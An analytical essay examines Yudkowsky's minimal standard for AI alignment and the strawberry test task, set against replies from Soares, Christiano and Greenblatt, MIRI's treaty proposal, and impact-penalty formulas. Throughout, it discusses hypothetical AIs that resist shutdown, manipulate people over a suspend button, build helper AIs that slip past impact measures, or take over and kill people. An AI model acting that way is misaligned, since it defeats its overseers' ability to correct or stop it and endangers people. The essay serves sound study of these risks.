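# Yudkowsky's minimal standard for AI alignment and the strawberry problem

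## Where the standard and the strawberry task come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for more than two decades that AI much smarter than people will probably kill everyone unless its builders first learn to control its goals. Two of his formulations often come up in arguments about how hard that is. The first is a minimal standard for success from 2022, when he said he would settle for a powerful AI that did one world-changing job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The second is a test task he has used since at least 2018, in which an AI has to make two strawberries that match cell for cell, without destroying the world.

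Yudkowsky uses both the standard and the strawberry task to counter a common misreading, that he calls alignment hard because he demands perfection, such as a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares every human value. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which contains the standard, he wrote that he was not asking for either of these, for absolute certainty, or for an AI that could settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. He said that anyone who thought he was asking for something that strict had "failed at reading comprehension".

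Yudkowsky would accept less than a proof, but an outsider could easily conclude otherwise from his work. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers did mathematics for most of its history. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published in transcript as *AI Alignment*, he went through papers on programs that try to prove their own successors trustworthy. He said he worked this way because if researchers state an idea precisely enough to put it on a whiteboard, other people can show that it is wrong.

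Yudkowsky skipped high school and university and is self-taught. He called himself a decision theorist in a 2018 podcast conversation with the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. The conversation is a good place to learn his vocabulary, because Harris kept stopping him to ask what the words meant.

### The basic concepts

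Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn and solve problems across most domains at or above human level. Yudkowsky told Harris that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. He attributes this breadth to learning, which lets people handle problems evolution never prepared them for.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend, though people disagree about how much this requires. Yudkowsky uses the word for both narrow aims, such as curing Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, and enormously ambitious ones, such as bringing about a happy intergalactic civilisation.

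Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent machine can't be counted on to develop good goals just because it is intelligent. He bases this on the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would keep growing food and doing science because paperclip production depends on both. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could do all the same planning without being paid, simply because making paperclips was its goal. He doesn't claim that every mind keeps its goals fixed as it gets smarter, and he thinks humans do not. The thesis also doesn't specify how likely any particular goal is.

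Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same strategies to be useful for very different goals. A traveller bound for Toronto and another bound for Tokyo both start with a ride to the airport. Similarly, an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds would both do better with more resources and computing power, and both would do worse if somebody switched them off. Yudkowsky insisted at Stanford that only the strategies converge, not the goals. A traveller can take a taxi to the airport without coming to value taxis for their own sake.

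Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, stop it or shut it down. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

### Two routes, and why Yudkowsky thinks both fail

These concepts come together in item 24 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky separates two fundamentally different approaches to alignment.

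The first is full value alignment, which means building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's version is Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). An AI with this goal would do what nearly everyone would agree on wanting if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast. He uses Bostrom's term "Sovereign" for such a system, because it would run the future on its own judgement and accept no human attempt to stop it. That would be fine if its goals were right, but nobody could fix them if they were slightly wrong. He also thinks that human values are too strange and complicated for anyone to teach to a machine on the first try, and that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody alive to try again.

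Yudkowsky held this view well before 2022. In the notes to *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a 2016 talk at New York University, he recommended CEV, his own ambitious proposal, as a target for "the second AI ever built", and only for builders who were already very confident that they could hit a complicated target.

The alternative is a corrigible AGI that does not want quite what we want and yet doesn't kill us or take over. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the website Arbital, where Yudkowsky and others explained such ideas, gives the example of an AI that people could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. The job has an end, the AI can check with its users when something is unclear, and it needs no more power than the job takes. Finding a safe way to do one valuable job might also be simpler than identifying everything that humans care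 about. It is difficult, though, to get the AI to *just* paint the cars, without painting everything else pink to be sure of missing none or running over people who stand in the way.

Yudkowsky rates this route as less hopeless than the first, though still lethal. He objects that corrigibility conflicts with how capable minds work in general. He compares getting a system to let people switch it off to training it on arithmetic until it understands how arithmetic works, then trying to make it hold, as one special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may well give the wrong answer on problems that resemble its training. On unfamiliar problems the exception will probably break, because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned.

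He could also draw on MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. The Stanford talk describes the attempts. A robot gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Pressing the robot's suspend button replaces this score with a second one, which is 1 if the robot safely suspends itself and 0 otherwise. The robot will press the button itself or trick someone into pressing it if it expects to do better under the second score, and will try to keep people away from the button if it expects to do better under the first.

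The natural repair is to make the two prospects equal, by adding a correction θ to the score for suspension:

$$\theta = \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U_{normal}\mid a]\;-\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U_{suspend}\mid a]$$

Here *a* ranges over the robot's possible actions, 𝔼 is the expected score, and the two *U*s are the scores for the cauldron and for suspension. The correction was meant to make the robot indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button, but it also gives the robot no reason to keep the button working. If an action changes how well the robot could do under suspension, θ cancels the change, so the robot behaves as if only the cauldron counted. It therefore has no reason to avoid disconnecting the button or building helpers that ignore it. Another approach was to look for a policy that is optimal given the chance of a press that the policy itself produces, but often no such policy exists.

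One group's failure to find a formula does not prove that none exists. The attempts also concern idealised agents with explicit scores, and nobody trains neural networks that way. Yudkowsky connects idealised agents to neural networks with an argument from consistency. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle forever. He says that an advanced agent will have shed such circular preferences, and that an agent without them acts as if it had a consistent score. The argument does not establish what that score would be or whether it would conflict with shutdown.

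A commenter beneath the Arbital page made the opposing case early on, proposing that the AI learn from human judgements that large side effects are bad, along with most of the other requirements, and that which ones are hard to learn be treated as an empirical question. The response in the same thread was that the disagreement might not become testable until a mistake would be fatal. Much of the later debate follows the same pattern.

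In item 24, Yudkowsky also explains why he thinks other people are optimistic about alignment. One approach is to build an AI that fully shares our values and so needs no off switch. The other is to build one that reliably lets us switch it off, even if it doesn't share our values. Yudkowsky thinks people move between the two, so that when one approach runs into a difficulty, the other seems to solve it. A plan has to choose one approach and deal with the problem specific to it.

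### From one strawberry to two

The strawberry example came out of work on the second route, and at first it did not involve identical strawberries. The earliest dated version appears to be in an Arbital article, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), which Yudkowsky last edited on 14 April of that year. The article is about how to teach an AI what a strawberry is. A teacher holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam and labels them, but the AI receives only a pattern of pixels. The teacher means the fruit that caused the pixels, but the AI could just as well take the label to refer to the pixels themselves.

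Yudkowsky's companion article, *Goal-concept identification* (2016), which he last updated a day later, includes the request "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He deliberately kept that problem small by setting aside the rest of human value, philosophical doubts about what "strawberry" should mean, and the question of how to stop the AI from mugging people for their strawberries.

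Within weeks, Yudkowsky had added safety to the task. In the abstract for his Stanford talk of 5 May 2016, *The AI Alignment Problem*, he asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". He offered this as a truer picture of the open problems than Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human. In the talk itself, his worked example was the cauldron from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which an enchanted broom keeps pouring in water until it floods the workshop. That October, in the abstract for his New York talk, he asked what could be hard about pointing an AI at human values "or simple tasks".

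The pair of strawberries seems to first appear in the February 2018 conversation with Harris, who had asked why Asimov's laws would not help. Yudkowsky replied that people who look for a clever English sentence are looking at the wrong part of the problem. He said almost all of the difficulty is already present in a task with no moral depth, such as getting an AI to produce two strawberries that are "identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". The cells must match so that the AI has to invent new biotechnology. He thought that getting the strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe was already 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%". He did not explain how he arrived at those figures, and they are best read as a measure of his conviction.

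### The essay of 2022 and its later edition

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong in June 2022. He wrote that he had tried several times to produce a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, had failed, and was now publishing "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Three preliminary points, numbered -3 to -1, come before the 43 items on the list. In point -3, he assumes that readers already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Point -2 sets the minimal standard, which also requires the AGI to carry out a pivotal task, one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

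In point -1, Yudkowsky says that none of this is impossible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He had used the same image with Harris, but with a textbook from sixty years ahead. In 2018 he worried mostly about delay, because a careless team might finish two years before a careful one. By 2022 he thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first critical try. He had already raised that problem at Stanford, where he compared an advanced AI to a space probe that has flown out of reach of repair.

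*AGI Ruin* does not mention strawberries, either in the preliminary points or in the 43 items. Later discussion joined the two ideas. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, published an essay, also in 2022, on why an AI's abilities might generalise further than its alignment. He described "the strawberry problem" there as something Yudkowsky had been pointing at for quite some time. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate that followed, describes Soares's essay as elaborating on a theme that is also in *AGI Ruin*. The overlap probably explains why people remember the strawberries as part of the list. It helps a little, in reading Yudkowsky fairly, to know that he was describing where the difficulty lies in 2018 and how little success he would accept in 2022.

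MIRI has since published an edited version of the essay for readers who are new to the subject. It is undated, but its opening cites a CNN report from March 2024, so it dates from that month or later. The new opening briefly defines orthogonality and instrumental convergence, whereas Yudkowsky had told newcomers to find a different introduction. The edited version mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", although the old phrase remains in item 11. The minimal bar, previously a negatively numbered item, is now part of the introduction as unnumbered paragraphs. Its wording is unchanged, including the misprint "a less than fifty percent change", where Yudkowsky plainly meant "chance".

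## What the minimal bar asks for, and whether it is set in the right place

Yudkowsky sets out the minimal bar in one paragraph of *AGI Ruin*, point -2. He lists stricter goals that he is not asking for, then says that even an AI that is less than practically certain to kill everyone is too much to ask of present techniques. He would accept a powerful AGI that "carries out some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

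Yudkowsky doesn't derive either number. A billion is about an eighth of the people alive. He calls anything better than these figures "a nice luxury", and he doesn't try to be precise because he thinks the exact threshold hardly matters. In his view, practically all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain, and a team that had managed this could probably get the risk under 5% "with only slightly more effort".

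Yudkowsky does not care what method the builders use, but he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the AGI will not kill everyone. An AGI that turned out harmless by luck would not qualify, because its builders need good reasons before they switch it on. The 50% is therefore a judgement about the evidence they have beforehand, since nobody can repeat a world-changing project enough times to measure how often it ends in disaster. People also disagree about whether any evidence available today could support such a judgement.

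### Why a harmless AI falls short

Half of the bar is the requirement that the AI do something "pivotal". Yudkowsky points out that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but building one does not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The rival he usually named was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining all talk of AGI safety.

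A pivotal act has to stop every such rival. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. Aligning an AI for this job would be needlessly hard, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over a very complicated world. Every real candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he picked an example he could truthfully deny advocating. He is candid about this, but readers have to trust him that the example is only "a mild overestimate" of the power required.

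He also argues that no weak act would be enough. If an act is so weak that any AI could do it safely, people could presumably do it now without AI. But they can't stop their rivals now, because those rivals are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. The AGI therefore has to do things that its builders could not work out. Having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool", he writes, but would not stop anyone. He compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it safe.

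In *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?* (2022), Nate Soares turned Yudkowsky's figures into a definition of a safe AGI. He expected that anyone who met this definition would probably do so by keeping the AGI too weak to be much use, and he wrote that the hard part was to build something "safe and relevant". For the same reason he prefers the word "alignment" to "safety", which he thinks tempts people to count a useless system as a win. Item 6 of Yudkowsky's essay originally said that "we" need to align some large task. MIRI's later edition is firmer, saying that this is what success in alignment means.

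### What Yudkowsky is comparing the 50% with

When Yudkowsky says "I'll take it" about a coin toss for a billion lives, he is comparing it with a future in which he expects nearly everyone to die anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that comparison. In the example, a rival's AGI has a 95% chance of killing all eight billion people unless somebody performs a pivotal act. The builders can choose between three systems.

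| Invented system | Stops rivals? | Its own chance of killing over a billion | Expected deaths, including those from rivals | Meets the numerical bar? | Leaves survivors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but useless | No | 0% | 7.6 billion | No, because it is not pivotal | Yes, but a rival then has a 95% chance of killing everyone |
| Pivotal but risky (kills everyone or nobody) | Yes | 40% | 3.2 billion | Yes | 60% chance |
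| Pivotal, certain to kill seven billion and spare one billion | Yes | 100% | 7 billion | No | Yes |

The risky system is a dreadful gamble, but it more than halves the expected deaths. It loses that advantage if the danger from rivals is below 40%. *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction threat by Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025), quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, though he has also said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. If the danger from rivals were 10%, the harmless system would lead to 0.8 billion expected deaths and the risky one still to 3.2 billion. So someone can agree with Yudkowsky about every technical difficulty and still refuse his bargain because they are less sure that everyone will die without it.

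The last system in the table shows that point -2 is loosely worded. The system is certain to kill seven billion people, so it fails the numerical test. Yet Yudkowsky also writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and this system leaves a billion. At the end of the paragraph he describes the challenge differently, as getting "a significant chance of there being any survivors". An AGI with a 60% chance of killing everyone and a 40% chance of harming nobody would pass that version but fail the numerical test.

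These formulations are not equivalent, and the one with numbers makes the most sense as the bar. Yudkowsky probably saw no need to choose between them, because he expects an AGI either to kill everyone or to be aimed well enough to spare nearly everyone. If those are the only two outcomes, any system that leaves survivors also kills few people, so the wording makes little difference.

### Whether a misaligned AI would leave survivors

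Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the outcomes in between are quite likely. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) he supposes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that the expected death toll would then be about half of the people alive, and that literal extinction would be only about 25% likely.

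Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. AIs that did not care about people would kill them as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. He adds roughly 4 points for AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5 for killing that helps AIs take or keep power.

Greenblatt expects survivors because keeping people alive would take little from the AIs. It would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very faint motive might therefore be enough. The AIs might have picked up some slight concern for people, or they might be rewarded for keeping people alive by someone else, such as aliens they met later. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough at around 70%. Even if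 such a small motive kept people alive, they might be living in a shelter on a ruined planet.

If he is right, three takeovers in four leave survivors, and anyone who took Yudkowsky's line about survivors literally would have to call each of them a success for alignment. The numerical test holds up better. Greenblatt gives no probability that more than a billion people die, but his average sets a minimum. Let *p* be the chance that more than an eighth of humanity dies. Those takeovers kill at most everyone, and the others kill at most an eighth, so an average of one half requires

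$$\tfrac{1}{2}\;\le\;p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{8},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\;\ge\;\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 43\%.$$

The true figure would be higher unless the deaths fell in exactly this pattern. So if Greenblatt's guesses are right, a takeover would probably fail the test, but by a smaller margin than Yudkowsky expects.

Yudkowsky had addressed a related hope a year earlier, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. This is the same fraction as $77 out of the $170 billion belonging to the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not hand over $77 just because he is rich, since he would also have to want to. He also doesn't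 think people could trade for the sunlight, because the AI could probably make more with it than they could offer in return.

This works against the claim he was attacking, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big, but not against Greenblatt, who also expects AIs to kill people if they have no reason to spare them. Yudkowsky grants that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight reaching Earth, would keep every human body running if something wanted to do that. He says that nobody can put such a wish into an AI with present methods, but leaves the argument for that claim to another time. Commenters on the essay complained that he had skipped the stronger case, made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that AIs might care about people a little.

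The comments on both pieces contain better replies to Greenblatt. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that an AI might care about people too little to keep them alive. Once it is taking the planet apart, air and food become expensive manufactured goods, and an AI willing to pay only one dollar for a person's survival will not pay for them. One of Greenblatt's readers put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, mainly because training good enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative. I would not put much weight on any of these percentages, but together they show that the line about survivors depends on a contested prediction.

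Greenblatt also says the answer should not change anyone's plans much, because the survivors would have lost control of the future either way. The minimal bar concerns only deaths, not loss of control, so an AGI that stopped its rivals, killed nobody and then ruled humanity for ever would meet it. Soares, at least, would want more than that, since he describes safety as a proxy for the real goal, which is that things go very well in the long run.

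### Whether 5% is close to 50%

Yudkowsky doesn't care exactly where the bar sits because, he claims, a team able to meet it could soon get the risk below 5%. Soares supports this claim with an analogy from computer science. A probabilistic circuit uses randomness and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If it is right 51% of the time, he says, it is probably not hard to make it right much more often.

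For circuits this is easy to show. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the errors on different runs are independent, one can run the circuit many times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 51% of the time, the majority of about 6,800 runs is right 95% of the time, and if each run is right 60% of the time, about 65 runs are enough.

This kind of repetition doesn't work for an AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act. After one wrong answer, nobody may survive to count the votes, and copies trained the same way will tend to share the same flaws. Soares says only that the two cases are "a bit like" each other, so he may only mean that anyone who knows enough to get halfway knows nearly enough to finish.

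That depends on where the remaining risk comes from. Suppose the 40% risk comes from ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance of causing disaster (the chance of avoiding all ten disasters is 0.95^10, or about 0.60). To bring the total down to 5%, the builders would have to cut the risk from each problem tenfold, to about 0.5%, which does not sound like only slightly more effort. Yudkowsky's account resembles this picture more than a single puzzle, since he writes in item 3 that people must "get a bunch of key stuff right on the first try" with nobody to tell them what the key things are.

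He could answer that the effort is small only compared with the work that came before it. A team that had reduced ten problems from almost certain failure to a 5% chance of failure each would understand these systems far better than anyone does now. That is plausible, but neither he nor Soares argues for it in any detail. If they are wrong and the risk falls gradually, builders could spend years with it at 40%, then 30%, then 20%, and the level at which they chose to switch the system on would matter a great deal.

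### Whether safety needs one decisive act

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but he called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which would have to be decisive on its own. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

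This stems from a disagreement about timing. Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe cannot do anything decisive. Christiano expects AIs to be very useful for research before they are catastrophically dangerous. By the time they can double the pace of AI research, he expects them to be able to greatly speed up alignment work too. He thinks people could check that work, because verifying a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He concedes that this does not eliminate the problem.

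Christiano also objected on political grounds. A company able to destroy the world's computer chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly they would respond and "how toxic this kind of plan is". Restricting powerful computers through ordinary policy work would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still gave it better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival.

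A later reply to Christiano, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, suggests talking about an "AI defense system" instead of a pivotal act. This leaves open what form the protection takes, but the aligned AI must still be capable enough to be part of it. Yudkowsky's capability requirement seems right to keep, because an AI that is safe only because it does nothing wouldn't help even if the protection came from many small efforts.

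If Christiano is right, though, the 50% limit would have to cover the whole effort rather than each system separately. Suppose the protection comes from a hundred deployments, each with an independent 1% chance of killing more than a billion people. Each deployment's risk is a fiftieth of the limit, but the chance that at least one of them kills that many people is about 63%.

### From a pivotal act to a treaty

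In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just "decide not to build AGI". He argued that if all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for something close to that. MIRI (2025) says that technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022 and that it has since turned to raising the alarm, in 2025 largely through Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By June 2026, the stated aim in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) was to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed, and the group had published an article in The Hill asking the US government to lead the coordination.

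MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *New Report*, it would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. These measures cover both the hardware and the software in Yudkowsky's condition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

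The call for a halt is consistent with the minimal bar. The bar describes an AGI that would be worth running, but MIRI thinks nobody can build one with present methods, so it wants nobody to try. A treaty would also serve the purpose of a pivotal act without any AGI. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view of how to achieve that purpose, moving towards the ordinary policy influence that Christiano had favoured. In his 2024 essay about sunlight, he called a treaty that shuts down all work on superintelligence "anywhere" an answer to the problem of rival developers.

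Unless a halt were permanent, an AGI built later would still have to meet some standard. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the need for time to develop safe AI as one reason for a treaty, and Soares wrote in 2022 that humanity should build superintelligence eventually. In the LessWrong discussion of the *New Report*, a commenter answered the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by saying that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules. That identifies who would decide, but leaves open how safe an AGI would have to be. The 50% figure would be a poor guide, because Yudkowsky accepts it only as an alternative to almost certain death at the hands of a rival. If a treaty had stopped the rivals, people could wait and reduce a 40% risk, so they would have no reason to accept it.

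## How the strawberry task works, and whether it is a fair test

The strawberry task has several wordings, and some arguments about it depend on which one a critic has in mind. In the strictest version, from Soares, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, "and then do nothing else". Yudkowsky has often asked for slightly less. In 2018 he wanted the AI to put the two strawberries on the plate without destroying the universe. On a podcast in 2023 he described copying an existing strawberry so that the copy looks the same under an ordinary optical microscope, but perhaps not under an electron microscope, again without destroying the world.

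Soares thinks an AI that passed would have to be very capable, because matching the cells is so hard. He also thinks its builders would have to be able to direct it, because it made strawberries and not something else. If it then did nothing else, he thinks it would either be corrigible or have learned very precisely what people mean by doing nothing. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to build AIs that change the world as little as possible, Naiff and Goel (2023) call such a system powerful, steerable and safe.

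The task requires a capable AI because Soares expects the other two properties to be easy to get in weak systems and to disappear in strong ones. He imagines a company that trains its AIs in video games. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from the game and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AIs become able to master physics and bioengineering, and the shutdown training stops working.

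One critic of the task on LessWrong preferred a test in which a robot enters a stranger's home and makes coffee with whatever it finds, because anyone could check whether it had disturbed anything outside the house. A defender of the strawberry task replied that making coffee requires far less intelligence, and that people understand every step of the job and could even steer the robot by remote control.

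### Why the cells have to match

An AI could get two ordinary strawberries from a shop, but to make two that match cell for cell, it would have to invent what Yudkowsky calls "quite sophisticated biotechnology", which nobody could have shown it how to build. The task doesn't require the strawberries to match at the molecular level. The molecules in a fruit are always moving and reacting, so two fruits that matched for an instant would immediately stop matching. Yudkowsky wanted a task that is clearly physically possible, so that nobody could blame a failure on physics.

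The task is also morally simple, for a similar reason. In the conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky points out that the task does not sound like a trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several, and that it raises no deep questions about human flourishing. Everybody can agree on what a good result looks like, so if builders still can't get one, disagreement about ethics is not the reason.

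### What an AI might do to be sure of its strawberries

Suppose a very capable AI's only goal is to maximize the probability that two matching strawberries are on the plate. It works out the biotechnology, grows the fruit, sets it down, and estimates a 99.9% chance that it has succeeded. A person would stop there, but the AI still has a tenth of a percentage point to gain, because its instruments could be faulty or somebody could eat a strawberry.

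Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could next build other superintelligences to help, which would speed up the research and continue it if the original AI broke down. It could prevent people from shutting it down because, like a robot sent to fetch coffee, it can't finish its task if it is switched off. It could also build "giant fortresses around the strawberries". The AI could do all this without being hostile to people. Each step slightly raises the probability that it succeeds, and that probability never quite reaches 1, so there is always more it could do.

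He had made a related point about Asimov's robots a few minutes earlier. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot that took this literally would never obey an order, because there is always a tiny chance that somebody is coming to harm. The strawberry AI fortifies the plate because it also acts on a tiny probability.

Telling the AI to settle for 99% would not obviously help. The plan with the fortress also has at least a 99% chance of success, so it satisfies the instruction as well as the modest plan does. What the AI lacks is a reason to prefer the modest plan, and the natural way to supply one is to charge it for the changes it makes:

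$$\text{score}(\pi)=P(\text{strawberries}\mid\pi)\;-\;\lambda\,D(\pi,\text{baseline})$$

Here π is a plan, *D* measures how much the world after the plan differs from some baseline, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. The penalty works well with invented numbers.

| Plan | Chance of success | Impact *D* (invented) | Score with no charge | Score with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
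| Make the strawberries in a sealed laboratory | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Add helper AIs, disable the off switch and fortify the plate | 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999999 | −0.000001 |

Without the penalty, the fortress scores slightly higher than the laboratory. With it, the laboratory scores much higher, and it would still win for any λ between about one millionth and 0.999. The builders therefore don't have to choose λ very carefully, but they do have to define *D*. I made up the *D* values in the table.

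### Why "do nothing else" is hard to write down

Any plan for making strawberries changes the world, because it takes atoms from somewhere, uses electricity in the laboratory, and requires the AI to invent a new technology. One defender of the task took "nothing else" to mean that the AI must not steer or directly affect the large-scale state of the world. On this reading, people could put everything the AI needed into a room or a football stadium, and it would have to work with what was there.

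To turn this into something a machine can calculate, its builders need a baseline to compare the world with. Naiff and Goel consider three baselines and find a fault in each. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI was switched on, the AI has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If it is the world as it would have been had the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to undo its own effects. For example, if doctors had started treating patients with the strawberry biotechnology, the patients' recovery would count as an impact, and the AI would do better by reversing it.

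The remaining candidate for the baseline is the world as it would be if the AI stopped acting now, but stopping can be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. The baseline then includes a crash, so steering safely round the bend counts as a large impact.

The AI also needs a measure of how far the world has moved from the baseline, and the amount of matter displaced is a poor one. Suppose the AI's work disturbs the Earth's motion very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets are in noticeably different places. By that measure, this would be a far larger change than killing every human. People care far more about the deaths, but a measure that reflected this would depend on human values, which the strawberry task was supposed to avoid.

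One proposal is to track some twenty billion facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise the AI if they come out differently from what it would otherwise have expected. Another, called attainable utility, looks at how an action *a* changes the AI's own ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{impact}(a)=\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}$$

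*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the AI could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The measure is promising because power is useful for almost every goal. An AI that seized a power station would become better able to achieve hundreds of goals besides the strawberry task, and the measure would count all of those gains without anyone having to list what humans value.

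But the formula has a gap at the point where Yudkowsky's plan begins. It measures only what this AI could achieve, so if the AI builds a second one that it doesn't control, the second can gather power without raising the first one's impact score. Naiff and Goel report that this gap exists in measures that penalise an AI for gaining abilities, but not in those that penalise it only for losing them. The restrictions needed to make the trick work are loose.

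Even a perfect measure of the AI's impact would have to exclude some effects. Lifting a finger disturbs the air, which can eventually alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. Every action has enormous consequences of this kind, so the measure should count only the effects the AI can predict.

Some people would rather restrict what the AI thinks about. One suggestion on LessWrong was an AI that thinks only about a particular five cubic feet of space, so it would not think about its operators or its off switch. Another participant objected that an AI building nanotechnology in a small cube, without caring about anything outside it, might give off as much heat as a nuclear bomb. The proposer agreed that this would be frightening in an AI as intelligent as physics allows, but had in mind one only slightly better than people, perhaps in Antarctica. Nobody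 in the exchange knew how to train an AI to ignore the rest of the world.

### A hundred years of gardening

All this assumes that the task requires an AI capable enough to be dangerous. The LessWrong writer faul_sname doubted this and sketched how people might do the task themselves.

The researchers would find a way to preserve the plate for decades or centuries. They would obtain genetically identical strawberry ovules and learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant, as others have partly managed with tomatoes. Next they would cut the strawberry's genome to the minimum and grow the fruit in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, with cells that divided only in response to a signal such as a flash of light. They would debug this programmable strawberry until it grew the same way every time, then grow two and put them on the plate. faul_sname guessed that this would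 take a thousand people about a hundred years, and noted that they would then go bankrupt because nobody needs the strawberries.

The sketch is meant to show that the task may be hard without being mysterious. It might require learning millions of small facts, but no single brilliant insight. People can do and check plenty of that kind of work.

faul_sname wrote the sketch in answer to someone who found it wild to suggest that the job came down to routine laboratory work. That writer thought the simplest route might be nanotechnology or something equally strange, and that anyone who could manage it could probably mass-produce identical humans too. One objection to the sketch itself was that growth is chaotic, so tiny differences between two fruits would multiply with every division, and no fixed recipe could keep them the same. faul_sname largely accepted this. The researchers would have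 to watch the fruit as it grew and keep correcting the size, shape and position of the cells, probably with control finer than a single cell. By then the plan sounds a good deal closer to the advanced biotechnology that Yudkowsky had in mind, as faul_sname more or less conceded in saying that he had probably expected something like bioprinting.

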